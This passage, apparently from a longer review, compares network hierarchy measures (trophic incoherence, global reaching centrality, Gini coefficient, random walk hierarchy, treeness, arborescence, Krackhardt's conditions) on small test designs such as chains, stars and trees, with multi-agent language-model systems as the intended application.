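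Whether a shortcut makes a group less hierarchical is debatable. If a director regularly bypasses the middle managers, the levels mean less, and F₀ reflects that. But the fully connected acyclic design ranks every agent above or below every other, whereas the star leaves its six workers unranked relative to one another. If hierarchy means ranking, the fully connected acyclic design should score at least as well as the star, but it scores worse on F₀.

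### Other versions of the trophic measure

Not all papers that report "trophic incoherence" use this formula. In the original version, all agents that receive from nobody share one level, and every other agent sits one level below the average of those it receives from. The score is the standard deviation of the drops in level from sender to receiver.

Suppose a planner instructs a writer, the writer instructs an editor, and a style adviser who receives instructions from nobody also instructs the editor. MacKay and colleagues' method puts the adviser on the same level as the writer, which gives an F₀ of 0. The original method has to put the adviser on the same level as the planner, which gives a score of 0.41. The original method also gives the fully connected acyclic design a score of 0.68, but it cannot score the fully connected reciprocal design because every agent in that design receives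 from another agent. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) uses MacKay and colleagues' method.

Moutsinas, Shuaib and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Hierarchy*, extend the original in another way. Their "hierarchical incoherence" again measures the spread of drops in level. It is 0 both for a chain, where every drop is 1, and for the fully connected reciprocal design, where every drop is 0. They therefore report it with a "democracy coefficient", 1 minus the average drop, which is 0 for the chain and 1 for the reciprocal design. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues use F₀ but convert it to √(1 − F₀), so that higher values mean more direction. On that scale, the fully connected acyclic design scores 0.87.

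### Order without shape

Czégel and Palla object that most hierarchy measures treat all acyclic networks as maximally hierarchical. They argue that people usually picture a hierarchy as a pyramid, with several levels that widen towards the bottom. A long chain puts the leader far from most of the group, and a large star gives the leader too many direct subordinates. A measure that gives the chain, the star and the tree the same score does not capture these differences. Trophic incoherence can differ between acyclic networks, but it also gives the same score to the chain, the star, the tree and the layered network.

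The cycle-based measures can also give high scores to graphs with very few links. If one of seven agents instructs another once and no agent gives any other instruction, the graph has a single link and scores 1 on both Krackhardt's hierarchy and flow hierarchy. When links are scarce, high scores can also arise by chance. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues found orderability close to 1 in electronic circuits, but they would expect similar values in very sparse random graphs.

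In their defence, these measures were designed to capture order. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues define a perfect hierarchy by three properties: order, a single commander for each subordinate, and a pyramidal structure. Orderability and feedforwardness cover only the first, and a separate measure called treeness covers the other two. Krackhardt likewise treated his measure as one of several dimensions of an organisation. In *Hierarchy depth in directed networks*, Suchecki and Hołyst (2013) measure only the depth of a flow hierarchy and present it as one aspect of hierarchy, not as a new definition.

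This defence works if a score of 1 means "fully ordered". It is weaker for flow hierarchy, which Luo and Magee proposed as a measure of hierarchy in its own right. *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) similarly objects that the share of links that lie on no cycle adds nothing to a test for cycles.

Flow hierarchy can also be too strict. *Circular Directional Flow Decomposition of Networks* (2025) criticises it for treating everything that travels along a cycle as circular, even when most of it goes one way. If a manager sends a worker 100 messages and gets one back, both links lie on a cycle, so flow hierarchy is 0, meaning no hierarchy. Trophic incoherence, for which 0 means a perfect hierarchy, is 0.04 when links are weighted by the number of messages.

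Zafeiris and Vicsek describe another remedy: finding the smallest share of links whose removal would leave no cycles. They illustrate it with a graph in which every link lies on a cycle but all the cycles share one link, so removing that link is enough. In the fully connected reciprocal design, one link from each pair must be removed, so the share is 21/42, or 0.5.

Trophic incoherence has a weakness as a measure because it combines two departures from a perfect hierarchy, cycles and links that skip levels, in one number. *DAG-ness* describes it as mathematically entangled with cycles. For example, in a fully connected acyclic group of eight agents, F₀ is (8 − 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.25, entirely because of links that skip levels. In a star of eight agents where one worker answers the hub, two of the eight links have a misfit of 1 and the other six have a misfit of 0, so F₀ is also 0.25. Flow hierarchy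 distinguishes the two groups, with a value of 1 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

The chain, the star and the tree tie on every measure in this family, so no such combination separates them. Krackhardt's counts of one-way pairs differ, with 21 in the chain, 10 in the tree and 6 in the star, but dividing each count by the number of connected pairs removes the difference.

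## Measures of reach and concentration

Global reaching centrality (GRC) depends on how much agents differ in the number of others they can reach. It therefore separates the chain, the star and the tree, which tie on every measure based on cycles and levels. In a star, the hub can reach every other agent and the rest can reach none, while in a chain the second agent can reach nearly as many as the first. The Gini coefficient also separates the three structures, using only the number of links that leave each agent.

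### How GRC works

In *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012) assume that an agent's rank should reflect its impact on the whole network. They measure impact by how many other agents it can reach, and they call a network hierarchical when reach is very unevenly distributed. Their links point from the agent with more effect to the agent with less, as in the seven-agent test set.

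For a network of N agents, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each agent i, count the others it can reach along the arrows, directly or through intermediaries, and divide by N − 1. This share is the agent's local reaching centrality, C(i).
2. Find the largest share, C_max.
3. Subtract each agent's share from C_max and add up these shortfalls.
4. Divide the sum by N − 1.

As a formula:

GRC = Σ [C_max − C(i)] / (N − 1)

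In the binary tree, the root reaches all six other agents, so its share is 6/6 = 1, which is also C_max. Each of the two middle managers reaches its own two workers and has a share of 2/6 = 1/3. The four workers reach nobody, so their share is 0. The shortfalls from C_max are 0 for the root, 2/3 for each manager and 1 for each worker, and they add up to 2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1 = 16/3. Dividing by 6 gives 16/18, or about 0.89.

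The table counts each shortfall in agents instead of shares because whole numbers make the designs easier to compare. The divisor therefore becomes 6 × 6 = 36.

| Design | Others that agents 1 to 7 can reach | Sum of shortfalls | GRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 1.00 |
| Binary tree | 6, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 32 | 0.89 |
| Chain | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 21 | 0.58 |
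| Layered (2-3-2) | 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 19 | 0.53 |
| Fully connected reciprocal | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only a star can score 1. The best-placed agent has no shortfall, and each of the other N − 1 agents has a shortfall of at most 1. The shortfalls add up to N − 1 only if one agent reaches all the others and no other agent reaches anyone. Since the other agents pass nothing on, the first agent must have a direct link to each of them, so the network is a star.

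The chain and the fully connected acyclic design have the same GRC because it depends only on which agents can reach which others. In the chain, agent 1 already reaches agent 7 through five intermediaries, so a direct link between them adds nothing to agent 1's reach. The other 14 shortcuts in the fully connected design don't extend any agent's reach either. The single shortcut that raised the chain's trophic incoherence to 0.51 therefore leaves its GRC at 0.58.

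The layered network scores lowest of the acyclic designs because neither of its two top agents can reach the other. C_max is therefore 5/6, and the second top agent has no shortfall. If agent 1 also instructed agent 2, the score would rise from 0.53 to 0.69.

Mones and colleagues also tried measuring unevenness by the standard deviation of the shares. It averaged 0.031 in their trees of 2,000 nodes and 0.222 in random graphs, so it would have made random graphs look more hierarchical than trees. This was part of the reason they preferred GRC. The standard deviation would also be of little use for the test set, because its values are so close together: 0.35 for the star, 0.34 for the tree, 0.33 for the chain and 0.32 for the layered network.

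### Is GRC too strict?

Coscia (2021), in *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist*, objects that perfect hierarchies can score below 1 on GRC. He considers a hierarchy perfect if it has no cycles, one agent has no boss and every other agent has exactly one. His example is a tree that meets these conditions and scores 0.89, the same as the binary tree above. No tree with middle managers can score 1, because a middle manager can reach at least one other agent and so has a smaller shortfall than a worker.

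For trees, the size of the deduction follows from a short calculation. Adding up everyone's reach counts each agent once for every superior above it. An agent's number of superiors is also its number of steps from the root. If the agents below the root are on average d steps from it, everyone's reach therefore adds up to (N − 1)d. The root reaches N − 1 others, so the shortfalls add up to N(N − 1) − (N − 1)d, and dividing by (N − 1)² gives

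GRC of a tree = (N − d)/(N − 1)

In the star, d is 1 and the score is 1. In the binary tree, two agents are one step down and four are two steps down, so d is 10/6 and the score is 0.89. A chain is also a tree in this sense. With seven agents, its d is 3.5 and its score is 0.58.

The deduction therefore depends on how deep the tree is relative to its size. The 2,000-node trees in Mones and colleagues average 0.997, which corresponds to a d of about 7 by this formula. Coscia's objection concerns a difference of only a few thousandths in large branching trees, but it matters more for agent systems, which often have fewer than ten members.

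A chain supports the objection more strongly than Coscia's own example. Every agent in a chain except the first has exactly one boss, and there are no cycles, so a chain is a perfect hierarchy by his conditions. But Czégel and Palla give its score as N/(2(N − 1)), which falls towards 1/2 as the chain gets longer, so a chain of 2,000 agents would score almost half a point below 1.

The rationale for GRC offers a partial defence. If rank means impact on the network, a middle manager with two workers has some of the impact that a star's hub would have alone, so the network should score lower than a star. By the same reasoning, the second agent in a chain has almost as much impact as the first. But Mones and colleagues describe directed trees as "maximally hierarchical", even though their formula gives the maximum score only to the star. GRC is easier to defend as a measure of how far one agent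 stands above the rest than of how close a network comes to an ideal organisation chart.

GRC's strictness can also be useful. Coscia draws an organisation with more bosses than workers. It has no cycles, so its flow hierarchy is 1, but its GRC is 0.22.

*Emergent hierarchy through conductance-based node constraints* (2021) argues that GRC gives chains and stars values that are too large, since neither is noticeably hierarchical. Coscia would score the chain higher than GRC does and this paper would score it lower, so no adjustment to the formula could satisfy both.

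### Loops and upward links

GRC has no separate penalty for cycles. Agents that can all reach one another have the same reach and therefore the same rank. In the earlier group of three pairs whose partners instruct each other, each agent in the first pair can reach five others, each in the second can reach three, and each in the third can reach one. The shortfalls from the highest reach, five, add up to 12, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives 0.48. This lies between the group's scores of 0 on orderability and 0.80 on Krackhardt's hierarchy.

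The position of a cycle need not affect GRC either. In the seven-agent chain, GRC falls from 0.58 to 0.50 whether the third agent also instructs the first or the seventh also instructs the fifth.

*Emergent hierarchy through conductance-based node constraints* describes this tolerance as a weakness, because GRC can rate a "flower graph" as very hierarchical even though it has many cycles and no discernible tree structure. But cycles can also bring GRC close to 0. Mones and colleagues report 0.043 for trust among 46 people in a consulting firm and 0.013 among 34 people in a manufacturing firm. A low score means that almost everyone could reach almost everyone else through the trust links. This can happen whatever the organisation chart looks like, and both firms may well have had managers.

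Mones and colleagues also tested GRC on networks whose amount of order they could adjust, which is close to the calibration that designed agent systems would allow. They started from a tree of 2,000 nodes and added links. A chosen share of the added links had to run from a higher level to a lower one, and the rest were random.

| Share of added links that must point down | GRC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.135 |
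| 0.3 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 0.290 |
| 0.7 | 0.452 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 |
| 0.9 | 0.775 |

The score always rises with the share, which supports using GRC to rank networks of this kind. The rise is very uneven, at about 0.16 between shares of 0.1 and 0.5 and about 0.49 between 0.5 and 0.9. Upward links lower the score substantially because a single one can let a whole branch reach everything below the agent it points to. The score at 0.8 is also almost the same as that of a seven-agent chain, which has no upward links.

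### Limiting the number of steps

GRC gives an agent full credit for reaching another agent through any number of intermediaries. This is questionable for language-model agents, since each intermediary may rewrite what it passes on. A variant counts only the agents that can be reached in at most m steps. *Hierarchy and control of ageing-related methylation networks*, a study of how chemical marks on DNA relate to one another, uses m from 2 to 5. Its rationale is that leaders should be able to send instructions over relatively short paths.

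| Design | One step | Two steps | Any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Binary tree | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Chain | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Fully connected reciprocal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chain and the fully connected acyclic design no longer tie when reach is limited to two steps. In the chain, the first five agents can each reach two others, so only the last two agents fall short of the maximum. In the fully connected design, every agent reaches all its subordinates directly, so the limit has no effect.

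The limit also adds a free parameter, and one of Mones and colleagues' conditions for a good measure was that it should have none. Papers that report "GRC" may have set it differently. Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy and ranking in fencing and tennis*, use the two-step version on networks whose links run from winners to losers. They find that men's sabre scores higher than men's tennis on GRC, that tennis scores higher on random walk hierarchy, and that the two are about equal on flow hierarchy. They suggest that tournament formats may explain the disagreement. Tennis players are eliminated after one defeat, which gives each tournament the shape of a tree, while fencers first face everyone in a small pool.

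Mones and colleagues also define a version for links of different strengths. For every agent that i can reach, the weighted version adds the average strength of the links along the path instead of adding 1. If a manager sends a worker 100 messages and gets one back, ordinary GRC is 0, because each can reach the other. With strengths of 1 and 0.01, the weighted version gives 0.99. The message counts need rescaling first, because the raw counts would give 99.

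### The undirected version

If a log shows only that two agents communicated, the links have no direction. In a connected group without directions, everyone can reach everyone, so counting reachable agents would always give 0. Mones and colleagues therefore replace the count with closeness:

C(i) = (sum of 1/distance from i to every other agent) / (N − 1)

A direct neighbour adds 1 to the sum, an agent two steps away adds 1/2, and one three steps away adds 1/3. The rest of the calculation is the same as before. *Combining urban scaling and polycentricity to explain socio-economic status of urban regions* applies this formula to the municipalities of metropolitan areas. It describes C(i) as 1 when i can reach all the others, but the formula gives 1 only if all of them are direct neighbours.

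| Design, ignoring directions | Undirected GRC | Agents with the highest C(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.42 | Hub (1.00) |
| Binary tree | 0.15 | Two middle managers (0.69) |
| Chain | 0.09 | Fourth agent (0.61) |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 0.06 | Three agents in the middle layer (0.83) |
| Fully connected, either kind | 0 | All seven (1.00) |

These values cannot be compared with directed GRC values. On the undirected version, a star scores (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)), which stays below 0.5 however many workers the hub has. The fully connected acyclic design drops from 0.58 to 0, because without directions it is the same graph as the reciprocal one.

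In the binary tree, each middle manager scores 0.69 and the root scores 0.67. A manager is one step from each of its own two workers, while the root is two steps from them, which gives the manager an advantage of 2 × 1/2 = 1. The root is one step from the other manager instead of two, which is worth 1/2, and two steps from that manager's two workers instead of three, which is worth 1/6 for each worker. The root's advantages add up to 5/6, so the manager's total is higher by 1/6 before the division by 6.

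This result depends on the root having only two subordinates. If it had three managers with two workers each, the root would score 0.67 and the managers 0.59. But the problem is worse in the chain and the layered network. In the chain, the middle agent scores highest, and the first agent, which gives the original instruction, ties with the last, which only receives one.

The undirected version measures whether some agents are much more central than others. *Existence of Life in 2 + 1 Dimensions* (2019), a physics paper that compares families of abstract graphs, notes that this measure is large for graphs with a few hubs. In a star, the most central agent is also in charge, but in other networks it may not be. Mones and colleagues applied the undirected version to two networks of terrorists and found leaders similar to those in an earlier study. The earlier study also inferred its leaders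 from the network, so the agreement is weak evidence that either method found the people who gave the orders.

### Concentration of outgoing links

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, can also measure how unevenly outgoing links are spread over the agents. It equals the sum of the absolute differences in number of outgoing links, counting each pair of agents once, divided by the number of agents times the total number of links.

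In the binary tree, the root and the two managers each have two outgoing links, and the four workers have none. The number of links differs by 2 in each of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs with exactly one worker, and is equal in all other pairs. The differences add up to 24, and dividing by 7 × 6 gives 0.57.

The table also shows the coefficient of variation, another measure of unevenness, which divides the standard deviation by the average.

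| Design | Outgoing links of agents 1 to 7 | Gini coefficient | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.86 | 2.45 |
| Binary tree | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Chain | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Fully connected reciprocal | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |

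The star's score of 0.86 is the highest possible for seven agents, since the maximum for N agents is 1 − 1/N. The chain scores close to 0 because six of its agents have the same number of subordinates, even though the chain ranks all seven from top to bottom. The layered network and the fully connected acyclic design have such similar scores that the coefficient of variation reverses their order.

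Shimoji, Abe and colleagues (2014), in *Global network structure of dominance hierarchy of ant workers*, describe GRC as similar to the coefficient of variation because both reflect how unevenly outgoing links are distributed. However, the chain and the fully connected acyclic design have the same GRC but different coefficients of variation. Their Gini coefficients also differ, at 0.14 for the chain and 0.38 for the fully connected acyclic design.

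Ant colonies show why the number of outgoing links is an unreliable guide to rank. Shimoji and colleagues filmed six colonies for 20 hours each and drew a link from each attacker to each ant it attacked. Five of the six networks had no cycles, so their ants could be placed in levels. The ants that attacked unusually many others were near the top of the hierarchy but not at the top.

The Gini coefficient also does not depend on who is linked to whom. Suppose the binary tree's links change so that the root instructs agents 4 and 6, agent 2 instructs 3 and 5, and agent 3 instructs 2 and 7. Every agent has the same number of outgoing and incoming links as before, so the Gini coefficient is still 0.57. But the former managers now instruct each other, with nobody above them, and the root reaches only two workers, so GRC falls from 0.89 to 0.36.

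Czégel and Palla require that rewiring a network can change its hierarchy score even when every agent keeps the same number of links. The Gini coefficient of outgoing links fails this requirement because it depends only on how many outgoing links each agent has.

The Gini coefficient also does not depend on the total number of links. If one of the seven agents instructs one other and there are no other links, the Gini coefficient is 0.86, the same as for the star, because one agent has all the outgoing links. GRC is only 0.17, because that agent reaches just one of the six others.

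## Measures of branching: telling a tree from a chain or a star

GRC and the Gini coefficient both rank the star first, the tree second and the chain third, but Czégel and Palla think the tree should come first. Their objection to chains and stars gets stronger as groups grow. In a chain of 1,000 agents, the first agent is on average 500 steps from the others. In a star of 1,000, the hub has 999 direct subordinates. In a binary tree of 1,023 agents, the root can reach any other agent in at most nine steps, and no agent has more than two direct subordinates.

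Czégel and Palla's ordering of chains, stars and trees is a judgement about the concept of hierarchy, and no experiment could settle it. Distance and workload affect how well an organisation runs, but a badly run organisation can still be strictly hierarchical. In a pecking order, each hen dominates every hen below it. Most people would call this a hierarchy, although it has no branches. As a graph, it is the fully connected acyclic design. Someone who thinks of a hierarchy as a ranking rather than a pyramid has no reason to accept Czégel and Palla's ordering.

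### How random walk hierarchy works

When instructions in a group start at the top and travel down the links, someone who sees an instruction at the bottom could look for its source by following the links backwards. Czégel and Palla do this with random walkers, which start on every agent and move against the direction of the links. The network counts as hierarchical if the walkers collect on a few agents, because the source is then easy to identify, but not if they spread evenly.

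A walker on agent j moves to agent i, one of j's direct superiors, with probability

P(j → i) = 1 / (incoming links of j × outgoing links of i)

The first factor divides the walkers equally among j's superiors. The second reflects the assumption that a superior with many subordinates has less capacity for each of them. The walker stays where it is with the remaining probability. A worker in the seven-agent star has one incoming link, and the hub has six outgoing links, so a walker on a worker moves to the hub with probability 1/6 and stays with probability 5/6.

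If nothing else happened, all the walkers in an acyclic network would end up on the agents that receive from nobody, and the score would depend only on those agents. The method therefore adds new walkers all the time. Each round has three steps:

1. Add f/N walkers to each of the N agents, where f is a fixed number.
2. Let every walker move once, or stay, according to the probabilities above.
3. Divide the number of walkers on each agent by 1 + f, so that the total is 1 again.

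After many rounds, the distribution stops changing. The score is the coefficient of variation of the final numbers (their standard deviation divided by their mean), the same statistic used above for outgoing links.

The division in the third step makes older walkers count for less, so long routes contribute less than short ones. The *decay length*, λ, is the number of steps after which a walker's weight falls to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its initial value, and f = e^(1/λ) − 1. Czégel and Palla set λ to 4, so f = 0.284.

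The star is simple enough to work out by hand. Let w be the density of walkers on each worker, measured so that the average over all seven agents is 1. Each round adds f to w, keeps 5/6 of the result and divides it by 1 + f. Once the distribution is stable, this must give w again:

w = (5/6)(w + f)/(1 + f)

Solving for w gives 5f/(1 + 6f), or 0.525. The densities add up to 7, so the hub has 7 − 6 × 0.525 = 3.85. The hub is 2.85 above the mean and each worker is 0.475 below it. The squared differences add up to 9.47 and average 1.35, which has a square root of 1.16. Since the mean is 1, the star's score is also 1.16.

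The same equations give the other scores:

| Design | Density on each agent (average = 1) | Random walk hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | Root 4.73; managers 0.77; workers 0.18 | 1.54 |
| Chain | 4.51, 0.71, 0.63, 0.53, 0.39, 0.22, 0 | 1.45 |
| Star | Hub 3.85; workers 0.53 | 1.16 |
| Layered (2-3-2) | Top 2.48; middle 0.56; bottom 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 2.70, 1.17, 0.94, 0.79, 0.65, 0.50, 0.24 | 0.75 |
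| Fully connected reciprocal | 1 on every agent | 0 |

The tree scores highest, as intended, but only slightly above the chain. The layered network scores lower because two top agents share the walkers that a single root would collect. The pecking order, which is fully connected, scores lowest of the five acyclic designs. A walker there can move to many superiors, most of whom have many subordinates, so it moves up slowly.

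Unlike most of the measures above, this one can exceed 1. Its upper limit is √(N − 1), the value when all the walkers are on one agent. For seven agents, that is 2.45.

### What puts the tree first

The tree's lead over the star comes from the assumption about capacity. If walkers chose among their superiors without regard to how many subordinates those superiors had, every walker in the star would reach the hub in one step. The star would then score 2.45, the tree 2.10 and the chain 1.45, the same order as on GRC. The calculation therefore cannot independently support the view that trees are more hierarchical than stars, because that view is built into the factor for outgoing links.

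The assumption suits language-model agents when the hub writes a separate task for each worker, because it then has to divide its attention and context between them. If the hub sends the same text to everyone, adding a seventh worker takes almost no extra work, and the factor penalises a burden that does not exist.

In small groups, the measure can also give a higher score to a less pyramidal structure. Suppose the root of a seven-agent group instructs two agents, each of whom heads a chain of three. The levels contain one, two, two and two agents, so the group stops widening after the second level. Yet it scores 1.63, more than the binary tree's 1.54, because each superior within a chain has only one subordinate and walkers climb without delay. The advantage disappears in large groups, where the chains become so long that most walkers fade before they reach the root.

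### Why the decay length is 4

The choice of λ involves a trade-off. With a small λ, walkers fade after a few steps and can only detect local structure. With a large λ, the scores of some trees increase without limit as the trees grow. For a regular tree in which each superior has b subordinates, Czégel and Palla show that this happens once λ reaches

λ_c = 1 / ln(1 + (√b − 1)/b)

This threshold is lowest at b = 4, where it is about 4.48. Any smaller λ gives a finite score for every regular tree, and λ = 4 is the largest whole number that qualifies. The paper therefore describes the measure as parameter-free.

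For the chain, the star and the tree with seven agents, the choice affects the scores but not their order:

| Decay length | Binary tree | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.54 |

The choice of λ affects which tree scores highest. Among infinitely large regular trees, those with about four subordinates per superior score highest when λ is 4, and those with about three when λ is 2. Czégel and Palla chose λ to avoid infinite scores and had no evidence about the ideal number of subordinates, so the high score for four is not a finding about organisations.

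The measure distinguishes trees from chains and stars most clearly in large networks. The scores of chains and stars shrink towards 0 in proportion to 1/√N, while the score of a regular tree approaches a limit that, for a given λ, depends only on b, the number of subordinates per superior. With λ = 4, the limit is 1.90 for b = 2 and 2.96 for b = 4.

Real organisations are less regular, so Czégel and Palla also generated random trees of 1,000 nodes. Each node in turn received one subordinate plus a random number of extra ones, until no nodes were left. This procedure produces a chain when there are no extra subordinates and a star when there are very many. They averaged the scores of 100 trees at each setting. The average was highest at intermediate numbers of subordinates and much lower towards both ends, where the formulas give 0.15 for the chain and 0.14 for the star. The test shows that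 the measure still scores trees above chains and stars when branching is irregular, though it cannot show that this ranking is right.

One of their tests does use outside information. In the food web of St. Marks, a wildlife refuge in Florida, they ranked groups of species by the density of walkers and compared the ranking with trophic levels that ecologists had already published. The rank correlation was 0.593, compared with about 0.006 after they shuffled the links. This moderately supports using the walkers to rank the members of a network. It doesn't test the overall score, because nobody has independently established how hierarchical the food web is.

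### Treeness

Treeness compares the number of choices on the way down a network with the number on the way up. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues use it with two other measures, orderability and feedforwardness. It builds on an index for acyclic graphs in *Measuring the Hierarchy of Feedforward Networks* (2010).

Someone going down a tree from the root has to choose a branch at every level, but someone going up from the bottom has only one route. In a tree with its links reversed, such as a river system, the choices are on the way up and there is only one route down. Treeness uses entropy to measure the uncertainty about the route. For n equally likely routes, the entropy is log₂ n bits, which is 0 for a single route and 2 for four routes.

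The calculation has four steps:

1. Shrink each strongly connected component to a single node, so that no cycles remain.
2. Start at an agent that receives from nobody and choose outgoing links at random until reaching an agent that sends to nobody. The entropy of the route, averaged over all such starting points, is the forward entropy H_f. Doing the same upwards from the bottom gives the backward entropy H_b.
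3. Compute (H_f − H_b) divided by the larger of the two.
4. Strip the network layer by layer, first from the bottom and then from the top, repeat the calculation for every smaller network that still has a link, and average all the results.

In the binary tree, four equally likely routes lead down from the root, and one route leads up from each worker. H_f is therefore 2 and H_b is 0, so the third step gives 1. Removing the four workers leaves a root with two subordinates, and removing the root leaves two managers with two workers each. Both smaller networks also give 1, so the tree's treeness is 1. Reversing all the links changes the treeness to −1, which Corominas-Murtra and colleagues call anti-hierarchical.

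| Design | Forward entropy (bits) | Backward entropy (bits) | Treeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2.58 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary tree | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0 |
| Fully connected reciprocal | No routes | No routes | 0 (by convention) |

The formula is undefined for the chain. There is only one route in either direction, so both entropies are 0 and the third step divides 0 by 0. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues set the value to 0. *Measuring the Hierarchy of Feedforward Networks* justifies a value of 0 for chains on the grounds that they lack a pyramid structure.

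The convention agrees with their definition of a perfect hierarchy, in which one agent is at the top, every commander has at least two subordinates, and all the agents at the bottom are the same number of steps from the top. A chain fails the second condition. A star meets all three, because the definition does not limit the number of subordinates or require middle managers. Treeness therefore separates the chain from the tree but not the star from the tree. It also ranks the star above the chain, whereas random walk hierarchy ranks the chain above the star.

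A small change to a chain can raise its treeness considerably. If the fifth agent in the seven-agent chain instructs both the sixth and the seventh, the longest path has five links, and stripping the layers gives eight networks in addition to the original. The original and the four networks made by stripping layers from the top all contain the fork and score 1. The four made by stripping layers from the bottom are plain chains and score 0. Treeness is therefore 5/9, or 0.56.

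The position of the fork also matters. If the first agent instructs the second and the third, and the chain continues from the third, removing either the top or the bottom layer destroys the fork. Only the unpruned network then scores 1, so treeness is 1/9, or 0.11. Both networks have six links and one superior with two subordinates, but their treeness scores differ by a factor of five.

A treeness of 0 can arise in several ways. Reversing a network changes the sign of its treeness, so any network that looks the same after reversal must score 0. This explains the scores of the layered and the fully connected acyclic designs. It also affects stars whose workers send their results to a collector. Adding a collector to a hub with six workers makes the network look the same after reversal, so its treeness falls from 1 to 0, although the hub still directs the same six workers.

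Adding orderability and feedforwardness to treeness gives each network three coordinates, but six quite different designs still occupy only three positions. The star and the tree are both at (1, 1, 1), the fully connected reciprocal design is at (0, 0, 0), and the chain, the layered network and the fully connected acyclic design all have treeness 0 and score 1 on the other two measures.

Few of the 125 real networks that Corominas-Murtra and colleagues measured came close to either extreme. A cell lineage, which records how an organism's cells descend from one another, had a treeness of 0.95, as expected when each cell has one parent. Ecological networks were around 0.35, electronic circuits between −0.2 and 0.2, and software slightly below 0. Random graphs were also close to 0, so by this measure a chain is no more tree-like than a random graph.

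### Arborescence

Another approach asks how many links a network would have to lose to become a perfect hierarchy. Coscia (2018), in *Using arborescences to estimate hierarchicalness in directed complex networks*, calls a perfect hierarchy an *arborescence*, meaning a tree in which everyone below the root has exactly one boss. His score is the share of the original links that survive the following procedure:

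1. Shrink each strongly connected component to a single node, treating several links between the same two nodes as one.
2. For each node with more than one incoming link, keep one and delete the others.
3. Divide the number of remaining links by the original number.

Coscia allows the second step to leave several separate trees, so a network with two heads who never share a subordinate can still score 1.

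In an acyclic network, every agent with a superior keeps exactly one, so the number of surviving links equals the number of agents with a superior. The score is therefore 1 divided by the average number of direct superiors among those agents.

| Design | Agents with a superior | Links | Direct superiors per such agent | Arborescence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, star, binary tree | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
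| Layered (2-3-2) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 6 | 21 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Fully connected reciprocal | – | 42 | – | 0 |

The measure does not distinguish between the chain, the star and the tree, because no agent in any of them has more than one boss. But it separates them from the layered and the fully connected acyclic designs, which get perfect scores on the cycle-based measures. Coscia's organisation with more bosses than workers scores 0.33, slightly higher than its GRC score.

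Coscia keeps the incoming link from the sender nearest the root, which he takes to be the one with the lowest closeness, defined here as 1 divided by the sum of the sender's distances to every agent it can reach. The choice doesn't change the score, but it affects the tree that remains. In the fully connected acyclic design, the first agent can reach the six others in one step each, so its closeness is 1/6. The second has 1/5, the third 1/4 and so on. Every other agent therefore keeps its link from the first, and the result is a star. Keeping the links between neighbours would have produced a chain with the same number of links. Coscia presents the remaining tree as an advantage of his method because it shows who stands under whom, but here the rule for choosing between senders removes the entire order among agents 2 to 7.

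Cycles can remove far more links than extra bosses do. Suppose the six outer agents of a star also pass work around in a ring. The ring is a strongly connected component, so it collapses into a single node with one link from the hub. Only 1 of the 12 links remains, which gives a score of 0.08. Reversing one link of the ring breaks the cycle. Each outer agent then keeps its link from the hub, and the score is 6/12, or 0.5.

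Coscia acknowledges that the measure is very strict on real data. He applied it to the hiring of computer science faculty, where universities recruit mostly from higher-ranked ones, and 77 of 3,053 links (2.5 per cent) survived. A few hires in the other direction are enough to close cycles, which merge many of the leading universities into one node. Coscia notes that this node does contain the top universities but provides no way to rank them. He therefore compares scores with those of randomised networks, and the hiring network's score stands out clearly from theirs.

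### Krackhardt's conditions

Krackhardt reached the same ideal differently, through four conditions that together describe a perfect organisation chart. One is his measure of one-way pairs, and another requires the group to be connected. The other two, efficiency and the least upper bound, concern branching.

*Efficiency* means that the group has no more links than it needs to connect all its agents. Connecting N agents takes at least N − 1 links, so seven agents need six. The chain, the star and the tree have exactly six. The layered network has six extra links, and the fully connected acyclic design has fifteen extra.

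The *least upper bound* condition, which concerns disputes, requires any two agents to have a lowest common superior, an agent who stands above both and below all their other common superiors. If one of the two stands above the other, the higher one counts as their lowest common superior.

All three sparse designs meet this condition. In the chain, the higher member of any pair is the pair's lowest common superior. In the star, the hub is the lowest common superior of every pair, including pairs that contain the hub. In the tree, every agent below the root has exactly one boss, so there is a single route from each agent up to the root. The routes from any two agents meet at the root, if not before, and the agent where they first meet is the lowest common superior.

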